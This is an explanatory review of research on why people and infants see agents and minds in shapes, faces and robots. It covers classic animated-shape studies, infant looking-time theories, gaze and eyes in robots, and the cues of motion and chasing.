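# How Eyes and Movement Lead People and Infants to See Agents and Minds

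## What it means to see something as an agent

An agent is a thing that acts on its own in pursuit of goals and responds to what it detects. People and other animals are familiar examples, but people also talk about machines, toys and shapes on a screen as if they were agents. Psychologists call this agency attribution, whether or not the thing really is an agent. Researchers study which observable features, or cues, make the attribution more likely. Eyes are one cue. Another is movement, such as when an object sets off with no visible push. A third is contingency, which means that an object responds to someone's behaviour soon after it and because of it.

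Much of the work on movement traces back to a film of about two and a half minutes, described in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (Heider and Simmel, 1944). Heider and Simmel cut a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc out of cardboard and filmed them, one small shift at a time, around a rectangle with a section that opened and closed like a door. The large triangle comes out of the rectangle and strikes the small one several times while the disc goes inside. The large triangle then follows the disc in. The small triangle opens the door, the disc leaves, and the two circle outside while the large triangle stays shut in. When the large triangle gets out, it follows them twice around the rectangle. The small triangle and the disc then leave the screen, and the large triangle hits the walls of the rectangle until they break.

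The experimenters asked 34 undergraduate women to "write down what happened in the picture". Thirty-three described living beings, mostly people but in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story. The remaining woman described only triangles, rectangles and circular motion until near the end, when she called the large triangle "he".

Heider and Simmel told two further groups to treat the shapes as persons, so we can learn little from those groups about how readily the impression arises. Their answers do show how far viewers agree. Of 36 women who watched the film and answered questions about it, 35 described the large triangle as aggressive or something close to it, and half explained the fight as two men quarrelling over a woman. Another 44 people watched the film in reverse. All but two still described it in terms of human actions, but their accounts varied widely. One described a prisoner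 and his executioner, and another a man struggling with Fate.

The agreement depended on which shape viewers took to be the source of a movement. When a triangle and the door moved together in contact, the movement alone did not show which was pushing the other, yet every viewer thought that the triangle was moving the door. Heider and Simmel attributed this to the rest of the film, in which the door never moves alone and the other shapes constantly do. Two shapes moving one behind the other are just as ambiguous, since the rear one may be chasing or the front one leading. Viewers relied on context even more when they inferred motives. A disc entering a rectangle has no visible motive, but when a fight was going on beside it, 11 of the 14 viewers who gave a reason in their free descriptions wrote that the disc was hiding or running for shelter.

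Describing shapes with words like "fight" and "chases" doesn't necessarily mean believing they have minds. Heider and Simmel used these words in their own summary of the film because, they explained, purely geometrical terms would have been too complicated. Their viewers may have used them for the same reason. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for treating a thing as if it had a mind, and Theriault and Young (2014) point out that people can take this stance without believing the thing has one. For example, a person can think of a car as having a mind of its own and still suppose that real mental states need something like a brain.

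Later work has partly strengthened the result. In *"Apparent Behavior" Revisited* (1973), viewers rated the shapes on sets of adjectives instead of writing freely, and the ratings supported the original descriptions, but the film was the same. According to *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes*, many researchers were still using it 75 years on, so much of the literature is based on a single plot.

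### Alive, purposeful, thinking, feeling

The 1944 answers mix four distinct impressions. The first is animacy, or looking alive. A viewer who wrote "birds" had at least that impression. A thing can look alive without seeming to have goals, as most plants do. The developmental psychologist Alan Leslie also separates living things from agents in *A Theory of Agency*. He includes growth and reproduction in the idea of a living thing but not in the core idea of an agent.

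The second impression is that something has a goal. Viewers who reported that the large triangle was trying to get out had connected its movements to an outcome that had not yet happened. The third impression goes further and credits it with thoughts or perceptions. Some viewers wrote that the disc went inside because it was afraid to watch the fight, or afraid of what the large triangle might do to the small one, which implies that the disc could see and could expect things. These answers also credit the disc with fear, an example of the fourth impression, that something has feelings. Thirty-four of the 36 women in the question group said the large triangle broke the walls out of anger and frustration. However, they had already agreed to treat it as a person, and asking why it broke the house tends to prompt an answer about feelings.

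Psychologists use the term "mental-state attribution" for seeing something as having thoughts, perceptions or feelings. Evidence that a person has one of the four impressions is weak evidence that they have the next. For example, someone may see a shape as heading for a target without having any view on whether it feels anything.

### Two meanings of "agency"

The word "agency" is confusing because infant researchers and survey researchers use it for different things. In infant research, an object needs to do little to count as an agent. *Motion, identity and the bias toward agency* (Fields, 2014) treats an object's changing direction by itself, and so getting round an obstacle, as a sign of agency. Leslie's definition is stricter but still describes a kind of object, one that has its own source of energy, acts towards goals and reacts to what it perceives. He warns against using the word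 for any momentary cause. A stone that breaks a window, for example, causes the breakage but is still a mere object.

On survey scales, "agency" means something much closer to mature competence. The usage comes from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), for which Gray, Gray and Wegner collected 2,399 completed online surveys. Respondents compared 13 characters in pairs, among them a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot named Kismet. Each survey covered one question, such as which of the two is more able to feel pain, and 18 of the questions were about mental capacities. The researchers averaged each character's score on each capacity, then used factor analysis to group the capacities whose scores rose and fell together across characters.

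Gray and colleagues found two groups of mental capacities. The first, which they called Experience, covered hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy, and accounted for 88% of the variance. The second, Agency, covered self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought, and accounted for 8%. God scored high on Agency and low on Experience.

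An infant researcher would plainly call an animal that wants food and goes after it an agent, but on the survey its desire counts towards Experience. A moving square that infants treat as an agent need not have any of the seven capacities on the survey's Agency list. Calling the survey scales "rated agency" and "rated experience" would help keep the two uses distinct.

Ratings of agency and experience predict different moral judgements. When Gray and colleagues asked which character would deserve more punishment for causing a death, the answers correlated at 0.82 with rated agency and 0.22 with rated experience. When they asked which character it would be more painful to harm, the correlations were 0.26 with agency and 0.85 with experience.

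It is less settled whether there are exactly two dimensions. The second factor is small compared with the first, and an analysis across 13 characters depends on which 13 the researchers picked. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, call the two-part conclusion premature. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, note that other researchers have proposed models with one, three or five dimensions, but they keep the two scales for their own survey of 975 people. They measure each scale by averaging two answers given from 0 to 100. The agency questions are whether an entity can make plans and work towards goals, and whether it can exercise self-control. The experience questions are about physical or emotional pain and pleasure. In both surveys people judged from pictures and brief descriptions, so the scores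 reflect what they believe about a kind of thing more than what its movement would make them see.

### Three proposals about where the impression starts

In *The infant's theory of self-propelled objects*, David Premack (1990) proposed that infants divide the world into objects that can start and stop moving on their own and objects that cannot. In his account, the relevant cue is a change in motion, whether from rest to motion or in speed or direction, not motion itself. The infant perceives a cause when one object sets another moving by contact, and an intention when a self-propelled object changes its own motion. Premack held that both perceptions are hard-wired and require the right stimulus but not long experience. He added that the changes must be frequent enough, and that a ball rising and falling in identical cycles would probably not look intentional.

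Premack made a stronger prediction about two self-propelled objects. If two balls bounce together, one gets stuck in a hole, and the other frees it, an infant should perceive that the second ball has the goal of affecting the first, and should expect the freed ball to reciprocate in some form. Premack and two colleagues tested part of this prediction on young children, though none were infants. Some watched the rescue in order and others watched its stages in reverse, until they lost interest. Then the balls swapped roles. Among the younger children, the swap revived interest only in those who had seen the stages in the proper order, as Premack had predicted. Among the older children, it revived interest in both groups. He suggested that they already knew such stories and could put the stages in order themselves. This is plausible, but it also means that the same test measures different things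 at different ages.

Leslie split the understanding of agents into three levels, each with its own processing mechanism. The first level deals with mechanics. Infants treat moving objects as carrying a kind of force (Leslie's own term, unrelated to force in physics) that passes to other objects on contact. An agent is an object with an internal, renewable supply of this force. When a hand and a toy move together, infants see the hand picking up the toy, even though both move identically, because they have seen the hand move on its own. The second level deals with action. Agents pursue situations that do not exist yet and react to things some distance away, neither of which can be seen in contact between objects. Leslie thought this level probably begins in the second half of the first year. The third level deals with attitudes to information. If a man jumps into a doorway because he wrongly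 thinks it is raining, the actual weather cannot explain the jump, so the observer must represent what he believes. Leslie saw the first clear evidence of this level in the second half of the second year, when children begin to pretend and to understand pretence.

Simon Baron-Cohen thought that Leslie had assumed too much was present from birth. The model in Baron-Cohen (1999), *Does the Study of Autism Justify Minimalist Innate Modularity?*, starts with two simpler devices. An Intentionality Detector draws the infant's attention to animate actions, which gives it chances to learn about goals. The infant also has an Eye Direction Detector, which draws its attention to the eye region of faces and gives it chances to learn what gaze reveals. A third mechanism combines the output of these two so that the infant can work out whether it and another person are attending to the same thing, and a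 fuller understanding of minds develops from there.

Even this account may assume too much. Baron-Cohen acknowledges a simpler one from John Morton and Mark Johnson, who propose only an innate pull towards face-like patterns and a second mechanism that steers the infant to learn about faces. In their view, eyes hold attention because they are the parts of a face that move a lot. Part of Baron-Cohen's case rests on patients who have lost social understanding but kept other abilities, or the reverse, though he concedes that such cases cannot settle whether the specialised machinery is innate or acquired.

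The proposals make different predictions about simple displays. If Premack is right, an infant should perceive intention in a block that starts moving on its own and keeps changing direction. On Leslie's account, the infant should infer only that the block has its own source of energy, and would need further evidence to see it as having a goal. Baron-Cohen treats eyes as a separate cue, so it is also worth testing a face that does nothing. All three wrote about goals, perception and belief. The claim that such cues also incline people to attribute conscious states came later, with the AGENCY model of 2011.

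### What the measures can show

Free description, the method used in 1944, doesn't put the idea of an agent into the viewer's head, but viewers may choose a vivid verb only because it is convenient. Ratings allow exact comparison between displays, but a person asked how alive a dot looks will give a number even if the thought would not otherwise have occurred to them. Parovel, in *Perceiving animacy from kinematics*, points out that neither method can separate what the visual system does automatically from what the viewer works out afterwards.

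Researchers have therefore turned to tasks that people can do well or badly, such as finding the one disc among many moving discs that is chasing another. Performance on these tasks depends less on participants' opinions. It can show that a pattern of movement affects perception, but not that the participant thinks the disc has a mind. Researchers also ask people to answer under time pressure, for a related reason. Fields cites a study in which even professional physical scientists, when hurried, readily accepted explanations of natural phenomena in terms of purpose, and he takes this as a sign that people explain things this way by default. But hurried people may also just fall back on familiar wording.

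Infants cannot describe or rate what they see, so most infant studies measure looking time. In a habituation test, the experimenter repeats an event until the infant looks less, then changes something and records how far looking recovers. Leslie and Stephanie Keeble showed six-month-olds a film in which one object hits another and the second moves off at once. Other infants saw the same film with a short delay at impact, which stops adults from seeing a push. Each group then watched its own film backwards. Reversal changed the direction and order of movement equally in both films, but it swapped the pusher and the pushed object only in the film without the delay. The infants who saw that film recovered more interest. Without the delayed film as a control, their longer looking might have reflected only the novelty of the reversed film.

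Even when looking-time data are good, researchers can disagree about what the infant understood. In *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (1997), Gergely and Csibra defend their claim that one-year-olds interpret actions by a principle of rationality, against critics who explained the same results with a different model. They object that the critics' preferred test is open to a simpler explanation. Fields adds that, across looking-time studies, infants may sort objects into agents and non-agents in perception, but the results don't imply that they are aware of doing so or have a concept of an agent that they could reflect on.

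Infants follow gaze when they look where another being, or an object they treat as one, has turned. This behaviour is useful to study because the infant does something. Leslie thought it plausible that gaze following depends on recognising that agents perceive things at a distance. But an infant could also have learned that when a head turns, something interesting is usually on that side, without any idea that anyone is seeing it. Word learning is a stricter test. By about 18 months, infants who hear a new word while looking at one object will check what the speaker is attending to and attach the word to the speaker's object instead of their own.

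## Eyes and the impression of a mind in adults

To follow someone's gaze, a viewer first has to find the eyes. Human eyes are easy to find because each has a dark iris on a white surround, and the two lie side by side at the same height. The white also makes it easy to see which way the iris has turned. Seeing this pattern, seeing that something is looking, and seeing that it has a mind are three separate steps. Baron-Cohen's Eye Direction Detector covers the first two. It draws attention to eyes, detects whether they point at the viewer or away, and leads the viewer to infer that their owner sees. The review *The Eyes as Windows Into Other Minds* instead proposes one process that draws attention to the eyes and helps people detect other minds, and another that lets them read emotions and thoughts from the eyes.

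In *The Tipping Point of Animacy* (2010), Looser and Wheatley cite evidence that faces, even schematic ones, catch attention faster than inanimate objects do. Two dots and a line can be enough to depict a face. But nobody thinks these marks are alive, so people must need something more before they credit a face with a mind.

### From eyes to looking

Michael Graziano and Arvid Guterstam at Princeton University think that the brain represents a gaze partly as movement, as if something faint were streaming from the eyes to the object. Earlier brain-imaging studies had found such a signal in areas that process motion. Other studies had found a motion aftereffect, the illusory drift people see after watching real movement, in the space between a face and the object it was looking at. None of these studies could show whether the signal has any use. In *Visual motion assists in social cognition*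 (2020), Guterstam and Graziano therefore added real motion, too weak for people to notice, to a display and tested whether it changed their judgement of who was paying attention.

Participants saw two cartoon faces, mirror images of each other, above and to either side of an object such as a ball. The pupils tilted downwards, but not far enough to point at the object, so it was unclear whether either face was looking at it. Randomly moving dots filled the background, but in a strip between one face and the object, 30% of the dots moved together towards the object. Only 7 of 657 people across six experiments reported noticing this, and the researchers excluded them. In the three main experiments (279 people), participants chose the face with the hidden motion as the more attentive one 52.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

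The other three experiments were controls. Participants chose the side with the hidden motion 50.8% of the time when the dots moved from the object to the face, 49.3% when compass needles replaced the faces, and 50.5% when the question was who would reach for the object first. None of these figures differed significantly from chance. But the effect in the main experiments was very small, about one extra choice in 40, and one of them produced a figure of 52.1%, close to the 50.8% for reversed motion. The best evidence is therefore that the main experiments, pooled together, differed significantly from the pooled controls. This difference shows only that added motion can bias a judgement about attention. The claim that the brain produces such motion by itself still depends on the earlier studies.

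In *Attributing Awareness to Others*, Graziano (2019) proposes that modeling someone's attention may amount to attributing awareness to them, which would make it easy to go from "it is looking" to "it has a mind." By attention he means the brain's processing of some signals more deeply than others. People who watch a man looking at a doughnut think that he is aware of the doughnut, and perhaps unaware of the bug crawling up his sleeve, without thinking about competition between his neurons. This simplified description of his attention is useful because people tend to act on what they are attending to.

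He argues for this claim with a thought experiment about a machine that has to predict what a man will do in a room. The dot experiments don't test the claim, because participants judged only how much each face was attending. Someone can say that a cartoon face is looking at a ball without supposing that the face sees anything.

*The Eyes Are the Windows to the Mind* provides more direct evidence that gaze affects ratings of mind. Its four studies compared direct gaze with averted gaze, and participants ascribed sophisticated, humanlike minds more readily when the gaze was direct. Participants answered explicit questions about the minds in three of the studies, and the fourth measured how likely they thought it was that a mind was present at all. Eyes were present in both conditions, so their presence alone cannot explain the difference. However, the researchers describe direct gaze as a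 signal of wanting to approach and averted gaze as a signal of avoidance. Averted eyes are also looking at something, so ratings may have risen because the face seemed interested in the viewer.

### When a doll's face starts to look alive

Looser and Wheatley measured how human a face must be before it looks alive. They took 20 faces of dolls, statues and similar objects and blended each with a photograph of a matching human face, in equal physical steps. Sixty students rated 11 pictures from each series on a scale from "definitely alive" to "definitely not alive". A picture was as likely to look alive as not at 64% human, rather than at the 50% expected if the impression simply followed the proportion of human face. The students also scrolled through each series in finer steps to find the first picture that looked alive, and on average they chose one that was 67% human.

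These percentages depend partly on the dolls. When other participants had rated a doll as less realistic, the image had to contain more of the human photograph before the face looked alive.

Two months later, 25 of the students rated the same pictures for whether the face could make a plan, could feel pain and had a mind. All three ratings correlated above 0.9 with the earlier ratings of being alive, and they passed their midpoints at about the same place in the series. In the survey by Gray and colleagues, planning and pain belonged to different factors, but here they rose together, probably because anyone who thinks a face belongs to a real person also knows that people plan and feel pain. The ratings therefore don't show that the students saw signs of pain or planning in particular features.

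The jump at the boundary could have come from the rating scale, if people were sorting the pictures under two labels. To check this, Looser and Wheatley showed 25 other people two pictures from a series, each for half a second, and asked whether they were the same. Pictures that differed were always 18 percentage points apart. People were better at spotting the difference when the pictures lay on opposite sides of the boundary. Their sensitivity, on a measure where zero means no ability to tell the pictures apart, was 0.78 across the boundary, 0.43 between two mostly human faces and 0.27 between two mostly doll faces. Pictures near the boundary contain more distortion from the blending, so the researchers also tested equally distorted pairs on the doll side, where sensitivity was only 0.46.

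In a last experiment, Looser and Wheatley cropped the pictures to show only an eye, the mouth, the nose or some skin, and 27 people rated these crops as well as the whole faces. Ratings of the eye alone accounted for 75.3% of the variance in ratings of the whole face. Adding the mouth accounted for another 5.2%, and the nose and skin added nothing significant.

Ratings of the eye accounted for about three quarters of the variance in ratings of the whole face, but this does not mean that eyes supply three quarters of the impression of life. Ratings of the mouth correlated with ratings of the whole face at 0.81, against 0.87 for the eye, so the mouth alone would have accounted for about two thirds of the variance. Mouth ratings added little to eye ratings because all the features in a picture were human to the same degree, which made the two sets of ratings largely redundant. A stricter test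 would put human eyes in a doll's face and a doll's eyes in a human one. Eyes were also not sufficient, since no single feature, even from an unaltered photograph of a person, had an average rating more than 68% of the way to "definitely alive".

Eye-tracking also suggests that people rely on the eyes. Cheetham, Pavlovic and colleagues (2013), in *Category Processing and the human likeness dimension of the Uncanny Valley Hypothesis*, recorded where 60 people looked while they judged whether faces were human or computer-generated. Participants looked most at the eyes, then the nose, then the mouth. But Looser and Wheatley's participants got very little information from the nose, so people can look often at a feature that contributes little to their judgement.

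Later experiments have confirmed the sharp boundary more clearly than its position. In *The Impact of Face Inversion on Animacy Categorization*, Balas, van Lamsweerde and colleagues (2017) showed 26 people blends of doll and human faces for a fifth of a second each and asked whether each was real or a doll. The answers switched abruptly, but near the middle of the series, with no significant shift towards the human end. The researchers suggested that people might need longer to see enough detail to reject an almost human face.

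Balas and Auen (2019), in *Perceiving Animacy in Own-and Other-Species Faces*, varied the viewing time from 160 to 640 milliseconds with 17 people and found no significant effect on the boundary. The boundary shifted significantly towards the human end in only one of six conditions, in which the faces were upside down and stayed on screen longest. Another possible explanation is that the studies asked different questions. Looser and Wheatley asked how alive a face looked, while the later studies asked people to choose between "real" and "doll".

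Turning a face upside down makes it harder to take in as a whole, so it can help show whether people judge life from the whole face or from separate parts. In the 2017 experiment, turning faces upside down changed neither the position nor the steepness of the boundary, as one would expect if people relied mostly on local details such as the eyes. In the 2019 experiment, however, upside-down faces had to be more human before people called them real, so the question is still open.

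How realistic a face must look before it seems alive also depends on whose face it is. Balas and Auen cite studies in which both adults and children needed a larger share of real face before they judged a face of another race to be real. They also cite evidence that feminine faces tend to look more artificial.

### Robots with and without eyes

Looser and Wheatley's series ended in photographs of people, but a humanoid robot can have eyes and still look plainly like a machine. In *Seeing Minds in Others*, ratings of mind stayed flat across pictures ranging from mechanical to humanoid robots, and began to rise only when the pictures included human features. If that is right, making a robot more humanlike in general does little to make people see a mind in it until they see something distinctly human.

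In *Robots with Display Screens*, people rated a robot higher on both agency and experience when its screen showed a face than when it showed none. Their ratings were not significantly higher for the more humanlike of two faces than for the other. A study like this provides little evidence about eyes in particular, because a face usually also includes a mouth and an expression.

Jari Hietanen, Samuli Linnunsalo and Dennis Küster isolated the effect of eyes in *The impact of eyes on attributions of agency and experience in humanoid robots* (2026). Dolan describes their procedure in *The presence of robot eyes affects perception of mind* (2026). They used an image generator to make 48 realistic, full-body pictures of robots. ScienceBlog's *Eyes Affect Our Perception of a Humanoid Robot's Mind* mentions two dozen robots, which suggests 24 designs in two versions each. One version had eyes, and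 the researchers digitally removed them from the other. The robots had the proportions of a child or an adult, and either a moulded face or a screen. Their bodies faced the viewer or turned away.

Two hundred adults from Western, English-speaking countries took part online. Each saw 24 pictures and answered four questions about each robot on a scale from one to nine, such as whether it could act with self-control or experience fear. According to heise online's *People are more likely to attribute consciousness to robots with eyes*, the questions also covered telling right from wrong and having a personality and consciousness. If four questions covered all of this, some must have asked about several capacities at once, and a higher score would not show that people were more inclined to think the robot was conscious.

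Robots with eyes scored higher on both agency and experience. The difference was larger for childlike robots than for adult-looking ones, and robots with screens scored slightly higher than those with moulded faces. Tampere University's press release *Eyes affect our perception of a humanoid robot's mind* (2025) describes the effect as consistent across these types of robot but doesn't give its size. The effect may therefore be small on the nine-point scale, or the scores may be low both with and without eyes.

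It is also unclear whether the eyes raised the ratings or the missing eyes lowered them. A face with blank material where its eyes should be may look damaged or unfinished. A robot designed without eyes does not have this problem, so adding a third set of such robots would help separate the two explanations.

### Whether the effect is "preconscious"

For their second experiment, the researchers recruited 100 new adults and used an implicit association test, in which people sort pictures and words as fast as they can with two keys. In one part, robots with eyes share a key with words like "autonomous", and eyeless robots share the other with words like "mindless". In another part, the pairings swap. If people are faster with the first arrangement, they associate eyes more strongly with agency. Fifty-one participants sorted words about agency, which also included "planful" and "passive". The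 other 49 sorted words about experience, such as "emotional", "sensitive", "impassive" and "unfeeling". A pilot study of 50 adults had helped the researchers choose the agency words. The pictures showed five of the robots from the first experiment, each with and without eyes.

Both groups associated eyes with the words for having more mind. Hietanen concluded that eyes increase the perception of mind at an early, preconscious level of processing. ScienceBlog makes the stronger claim that the brain links eyes with a mind before a person has finished registering the image.

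The test doesn't support either claim. Participants saw the robots clearly and had to tell the two kinds apart to press the right key. Their speed shows how easily they pair eyes with certain words once they have recognised both, not whether eyes affect perception before people are aware of them. The association could come from years of films and cartoons, or from knowing that creatures with eyes usually have minds. It might not be specific to minds, since "mindless" and "unfeeling" are unflattering words, and people may match them with an eyeless face only because they find the face unpleasant.

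To show a preconscious effect, the researchers would need to flash the pictures too briefly for people to notice the eyes, confirm that they had not noticed them, and still find a change in how they judged the robot. Guterstam and Graziano did something similar with their moving dots by asking participants afterwards whether they had seen the motion. The association test result suggests a more modest conclusion, that the questionnaire scores did not come only from what people were willing to say. Someone who thinks it silly to say that a machine has feelings can easily give it a low rating, but would find it harder to control small differences in sorting speed.

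Missing eyes weakened the association with experience even more among people with a strong interest in new technology. The researchers suggest that these people already expected modern robots to have some capacity for feeling, and that the blank face went against this expectation. That would fit the idea that removing eyes takes away from the impression of a mind. Linnunsalo also told Dolan that still pictures cannot show how far the effect extends to robots that move or speak.

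### Pictures of eyes and good behaviour

If eyes readily suggest that someone is watching, a picture of eyes might make people behave better. The best-known evidence comes from Bateson, Nettle and Roberts (2006), in *Cues of being watched enhance cooperation in a real-world setting*. They put a notice above the honesty box in a university coffee room, with a picture of eyes in some weeks and flowers in others. People paid nearly three times as much for their drinks when the picture showed eyes.

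Other researchers have struggled to find such an effect. *Eyes are on us, but nobody cares* (Fehr and Schneider, 2010) found that eye pictures did not make players in a money game more likely to repay another player's trust. *Artificial surveillance cues do not increase generosity* (Northover and colleagues, 2017) combined the available experiments and found that pictures of eyes and similar cues neither made people more likely to give nor increased how much they gave. *Do 'watching eyes' influence antisocial behavior?* (Dear, Dutton and Fox, 2019), however, estimated that such images reduce antisocial behaviour by about a third, though from a fairly small set of studies.

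The difference may arise because people can be punished if they are seen littering or stealing, but usually not for failing to be generous. A change in either kind of behaviour would not mean that anyone thought the picture had a mind, because the picture could simply remind people that others might be watching.

In *The Robot Eyes Don't Have It*, Pilacinski, Pinto and colleagues studied robots built to work alongside people. They found that people trusted robots with eyes marginally more, but performance was lower with those robots.

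## Movements that look alive or purposeful

The triangles and disc in Heider and Simmel's film had no eyes, so viewers could judge them only by how they moved. But the film has a chase, a fight and an escape within a few minutes, and researchers can't tell from viewers' stories which movements mattered. Later researchers used simpler displays, often a single shape on an empty screen, and changed one feature of the motion at a time.

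### One moving object

In the 1940s the Belgian psychologist Albert Michotte showed people rectangles that stretched and contracted as they moved. Parovel reports that this surprised viewers, who described a crawling animal without prompting. But a rectangle that changes length already resembles a soft body, a problem Patrice Tremoulet and Jacob Feldman avoided in *Perception of animacy from the motion of a single object* (2000) by using rigid shapes. Each shape moved in a straight line at a constant speed, changed speed and direction once, at the same moment, and continued in a straight line. The researchers described the shapes as particles under a microscope and asked people to rate each one from 1 (definitely not alive) to 7 (definitely alive).

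Ratings rose with the size of the change in speed and with the angle of the turn. A rectangle also looked more alive when its long axis stayed aligned with its path, even through turns, than when it moved at an angle to that axis. This is probably because most animals travel head first and turn their bodies when they change course, whereas a stick in a river can drift at any angle. Although the screen was otherwise empty, people often described the shape as heading for something they supposed was out of view.

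Many researchers explain these results by proposing that viewers infer a hidden source of energy. A stone moves only if something sets it moving, and friction and collisions slow it down. If an object speeds up when nothing is touching it, the energy seems to come from inside. Leslie thought that infants use a similar idea when they treat a hand as the source of a toy's movement.

Bouncing provides a good test because a real ball loses energy at every impact and rises less each time. In experiments Parovel describes, researchers varied how much speed a disc kept after each impact as it moved down and up a screen. Under some conditions, people saw the disc as jumping rather than bouncing. This impression was most compelling when the disc clearly had more energy than a bounce could leave it with, and when it went through several cycles. Premack had predicted that a ball rising and falling in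 identical cycles would probably not look intentional. He may still be right, because a disc can look alive without looking intentional.

The energy explanation also predicts that an object can look alive without speeding up or turning. In *Actual and illusory differences in constant speed influence the perception of animacy similarly*, Szego and Rutherford (2007) showed people objects that moved in a straight line at constant speed. People were more likely to see the faster objects as alive, even when the difference in speed was an illusion. Szego and Rutherford argued that friction would slow an inanimate object crossing a surface, so an object that keeps up its speed is probably moving itself. But friction would slow a slower object too, so this argument explains the effect of speed only if people also take high speed as a sign of greater power.

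The direction of a movement, not just its speed, affects whether it looks alive. In *Dissociating the perception of speed and the perception of animacy* (2008), Szego and Rutherford compared dots moving up and down a screen at the same speed. People judged the rising dots to be alive more often than the falling ones, and how fast a dot looked no longer predicted how alive it looked. Unlike falling, which gravity can explain, rising requires a source of power.

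Other features are harder to explain in terms of energy. Parovel lists studies in which objects looked alive when they followed C-shaped or S-shaped paths, or when a dot changed speed and direction like a fly. A leaf in the wind can do all of these things, and some researchers have objected that self-propulsion is too ambiguous to distinguish living things from nonliving ones. In one study Parovel describes, adults and children watched unfamiliar blobs move along similar paths and identified them as living organisms if the movement was directed at a goal.

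### What else is on the screen

If people are looking for a hidden source of energy, a visible one should weaken the impression of life. Tremoulet and Feldman (2006), in *The influence of spatial context and the role of intentionality*, tested this by adding a rectangular "paddle" to the display. People rated the moving object as less alive when hitting the paddle seemed to explain its change of course. They also rated it as less alive when the paddle was moving and appeared to knock the object onto its new path.

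People don't seem to check the physics of a collision very carefully. In *motion context and animacy*, a dot changed speed and direction just as it reached a stationary rectangle. The rectangle's presence was enough that observers tended not to see the change as intentional, even when the dot didn't leave along the path that physics would predict.

Context can also make an object look more alive. Tremoulet and Feldman put a stationary dot in various places near a moving object's path. In some positions, such as directly on the path, the dot raised ratings of animacy, apparently because the moving object now seemed to react to it. The energy explanation does not easily account for this result, because the dot supplied no energy and touched nothing. The result suggests that people also consider whether the object has detected something.

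Tremoulet and Feldman concluded that seeing an object as alive involves, and may even require, crediting it with at least minimal mental capacity. Their evidence is that ratings of animacy and intention rose and fell together. But people may have taken "alive" to mean "animal", and animals usually have intentions. A question about plants might have given a different answer. The results support the weaker claim that an apparent reaction makes a moving dot look more alive.

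### The walk of an animal

Animals' limbs swing as they move, and people are very good at recognising this pattern, which psychologists call biological motion. Gunnar Johansson demonstrated this in 1973 by attaching lights to the joints of a person who walked and ran in the dark. Viewers who see only the moving lights can tell that they belong to a living body, and later studies found that people can also judge the walker's sex, mood and identity.

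People find these displays much harder to read upside down. One explanation is that they recognise the arrangement of the body as a whole and turning it over disrupts this, much as it does with faces. Nikolaus Troje and Cord Westhoff questioned this in *The inversion effect in biological motion perception* (2006). They showed people humans and other animals made of dots and asked which way each was facing. In some displays they scrambled the dots, so that each kept its own movement but was no longer in the right place on the body. People could still tell the direction, but they did worse when the scrambled display was upside down, even though it had no body shape left to disrupt.

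Troje and Westhoff then inverted only parts of the display and found that the feet alone conveyed direction and explained why viewers did worse when the display was upside down. They proposed that the visual system has a "life detector", a filter tuned to the way a land animal's feet move. A foot lifts and then falls under gravity, so its path looks wrong upside down. Such a filter could detect an animal that was partly hidden or too far away for its shape to be clear.

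Thurman and Lu (2013) cite an experiment by Dorita Chang and Troje (2008) in which people rated how alive scrambled walkers seemed, rather than judging which way they faced. The ratings were higher for upright walkers than for upside-down ones, which is what we would expect if people have a life detector.

Thurman and Lu's own results suggest that people rely on more than the feet. In most displays of this kind, the walker's limbs move but its body stays in place, as if on a treadmill. Thurman and Lu let the scrambled figure travel across the screen. People rated it as more alive when it was the right way up and when it travelled in the direction its limb movements implied, rather than sliding backwards. Thurman and Lu also used the random arrangements of dots that people had rated as most alive to work out what shape they were implicitly looking for, and it resembled the typical body plan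 of a mammal. So people use both the movement of separate dots and their knowledge of what animals look like and how they move.

Biological motion also directs attention. In an experiment by Shi and colleagues (2010), a walker made of dots appeared in the middle of the screen, and a target then appeared on one side. People responded faster when the target was on the side the walker faced, even though the walker's direction did not predict the target's location. Turning the walker upside down removed the effect. Wang and colleagues (2014) found a similar effect with just two dots that traced the movement of the feet. It occurred even in people who didn't know that the dots showed someone walking, but was larger in those who did. The faster responses suggest that people noticed which way the dots were "going", which they could do without attributing a goal to them.

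### One object chasing another

The way an object's movement looks can depend on another object. In an ordinary collision between two squares, people see the first push the second. Michotte found that if the second square leaves about twice as fast as the first arrived, it sometimes seems to move on its own. Gaetano Kanizsa and Giovanni Vicario (1968) made it leave even faster, and before the first square reached it. People then said it was running away or afraid. According to Parovel, this suggests awareness but no goal, unless avoiding a collision counts as one.

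Chasing gives the pursuer a more obvious goal. Winand Dittrich and Stephen Lea (1994) showed people moving letters, one of which pursued another. Their ratings of intention depended on the pursuer's speed and direction and on how directly it headed for its target.

In *The psychophysics of chasing* (2009), Tao Gao, George Newman and Brian Scholl used a search task instead of ratings, to depend less on people's opinions. People had to look for a chase among identical discs moving on a screen. In some displays one disc, the "wolf", pursued another, the "sheep", while the rest moved at random.

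To make the chase harder to detect, the researchers varied its "chasing subtlety", the largest angle by which the wolf's heading could stray from a straight line to the sheep. At 0°, the wolf always heads straight for the sheep. At 30°, it can head up to 30° to either side of that line, which still brings it closer at every step if the sheep stays still. People detected the chase well when the wolf headed almost straight for the sheep, but less well as subtlety grew. Above 30°, according to Parovel, they could not detect the chase even when there was a good deal of chasing.

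A wolf can stray well beyond 30° from a direct path and still hunt effectively. If it picks its headings evenly from the full range and the sheep is far away and not moving, a wolf with a subtlety of 60° approaches at about 83% of the speed of direct pursuit. At 90°, the figure is about 64%. So people seem to be looking for something close to a direct approach, rather than simply measuring how strongly one disc's movement depends on another's.

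Gao and colleagues also had people steer the sheep and try not to get caught. People easily escaped a very direct wolf, because they could see it coming, and a very indirect one, because it was a poor hunter. They did worst against wolves in between, which closed in without seeming to, a tactic the researchers compared to stalking.

People also detect a chase more easily when the wolf and the sheep look like separate objects. Van Buren, Gao and Scholl (2016), in *The 'Units' of Perceived Animacy*, compared ordinary displays with ones in which lines joined the wolf and the sheep to other discs, so that each looked like one end of a dumbbell. The discs moved exactly as before, but people were worse at detecting the chase. The researchers had suspected this because people rarely see a living thing attached to a larger, lifeless object.

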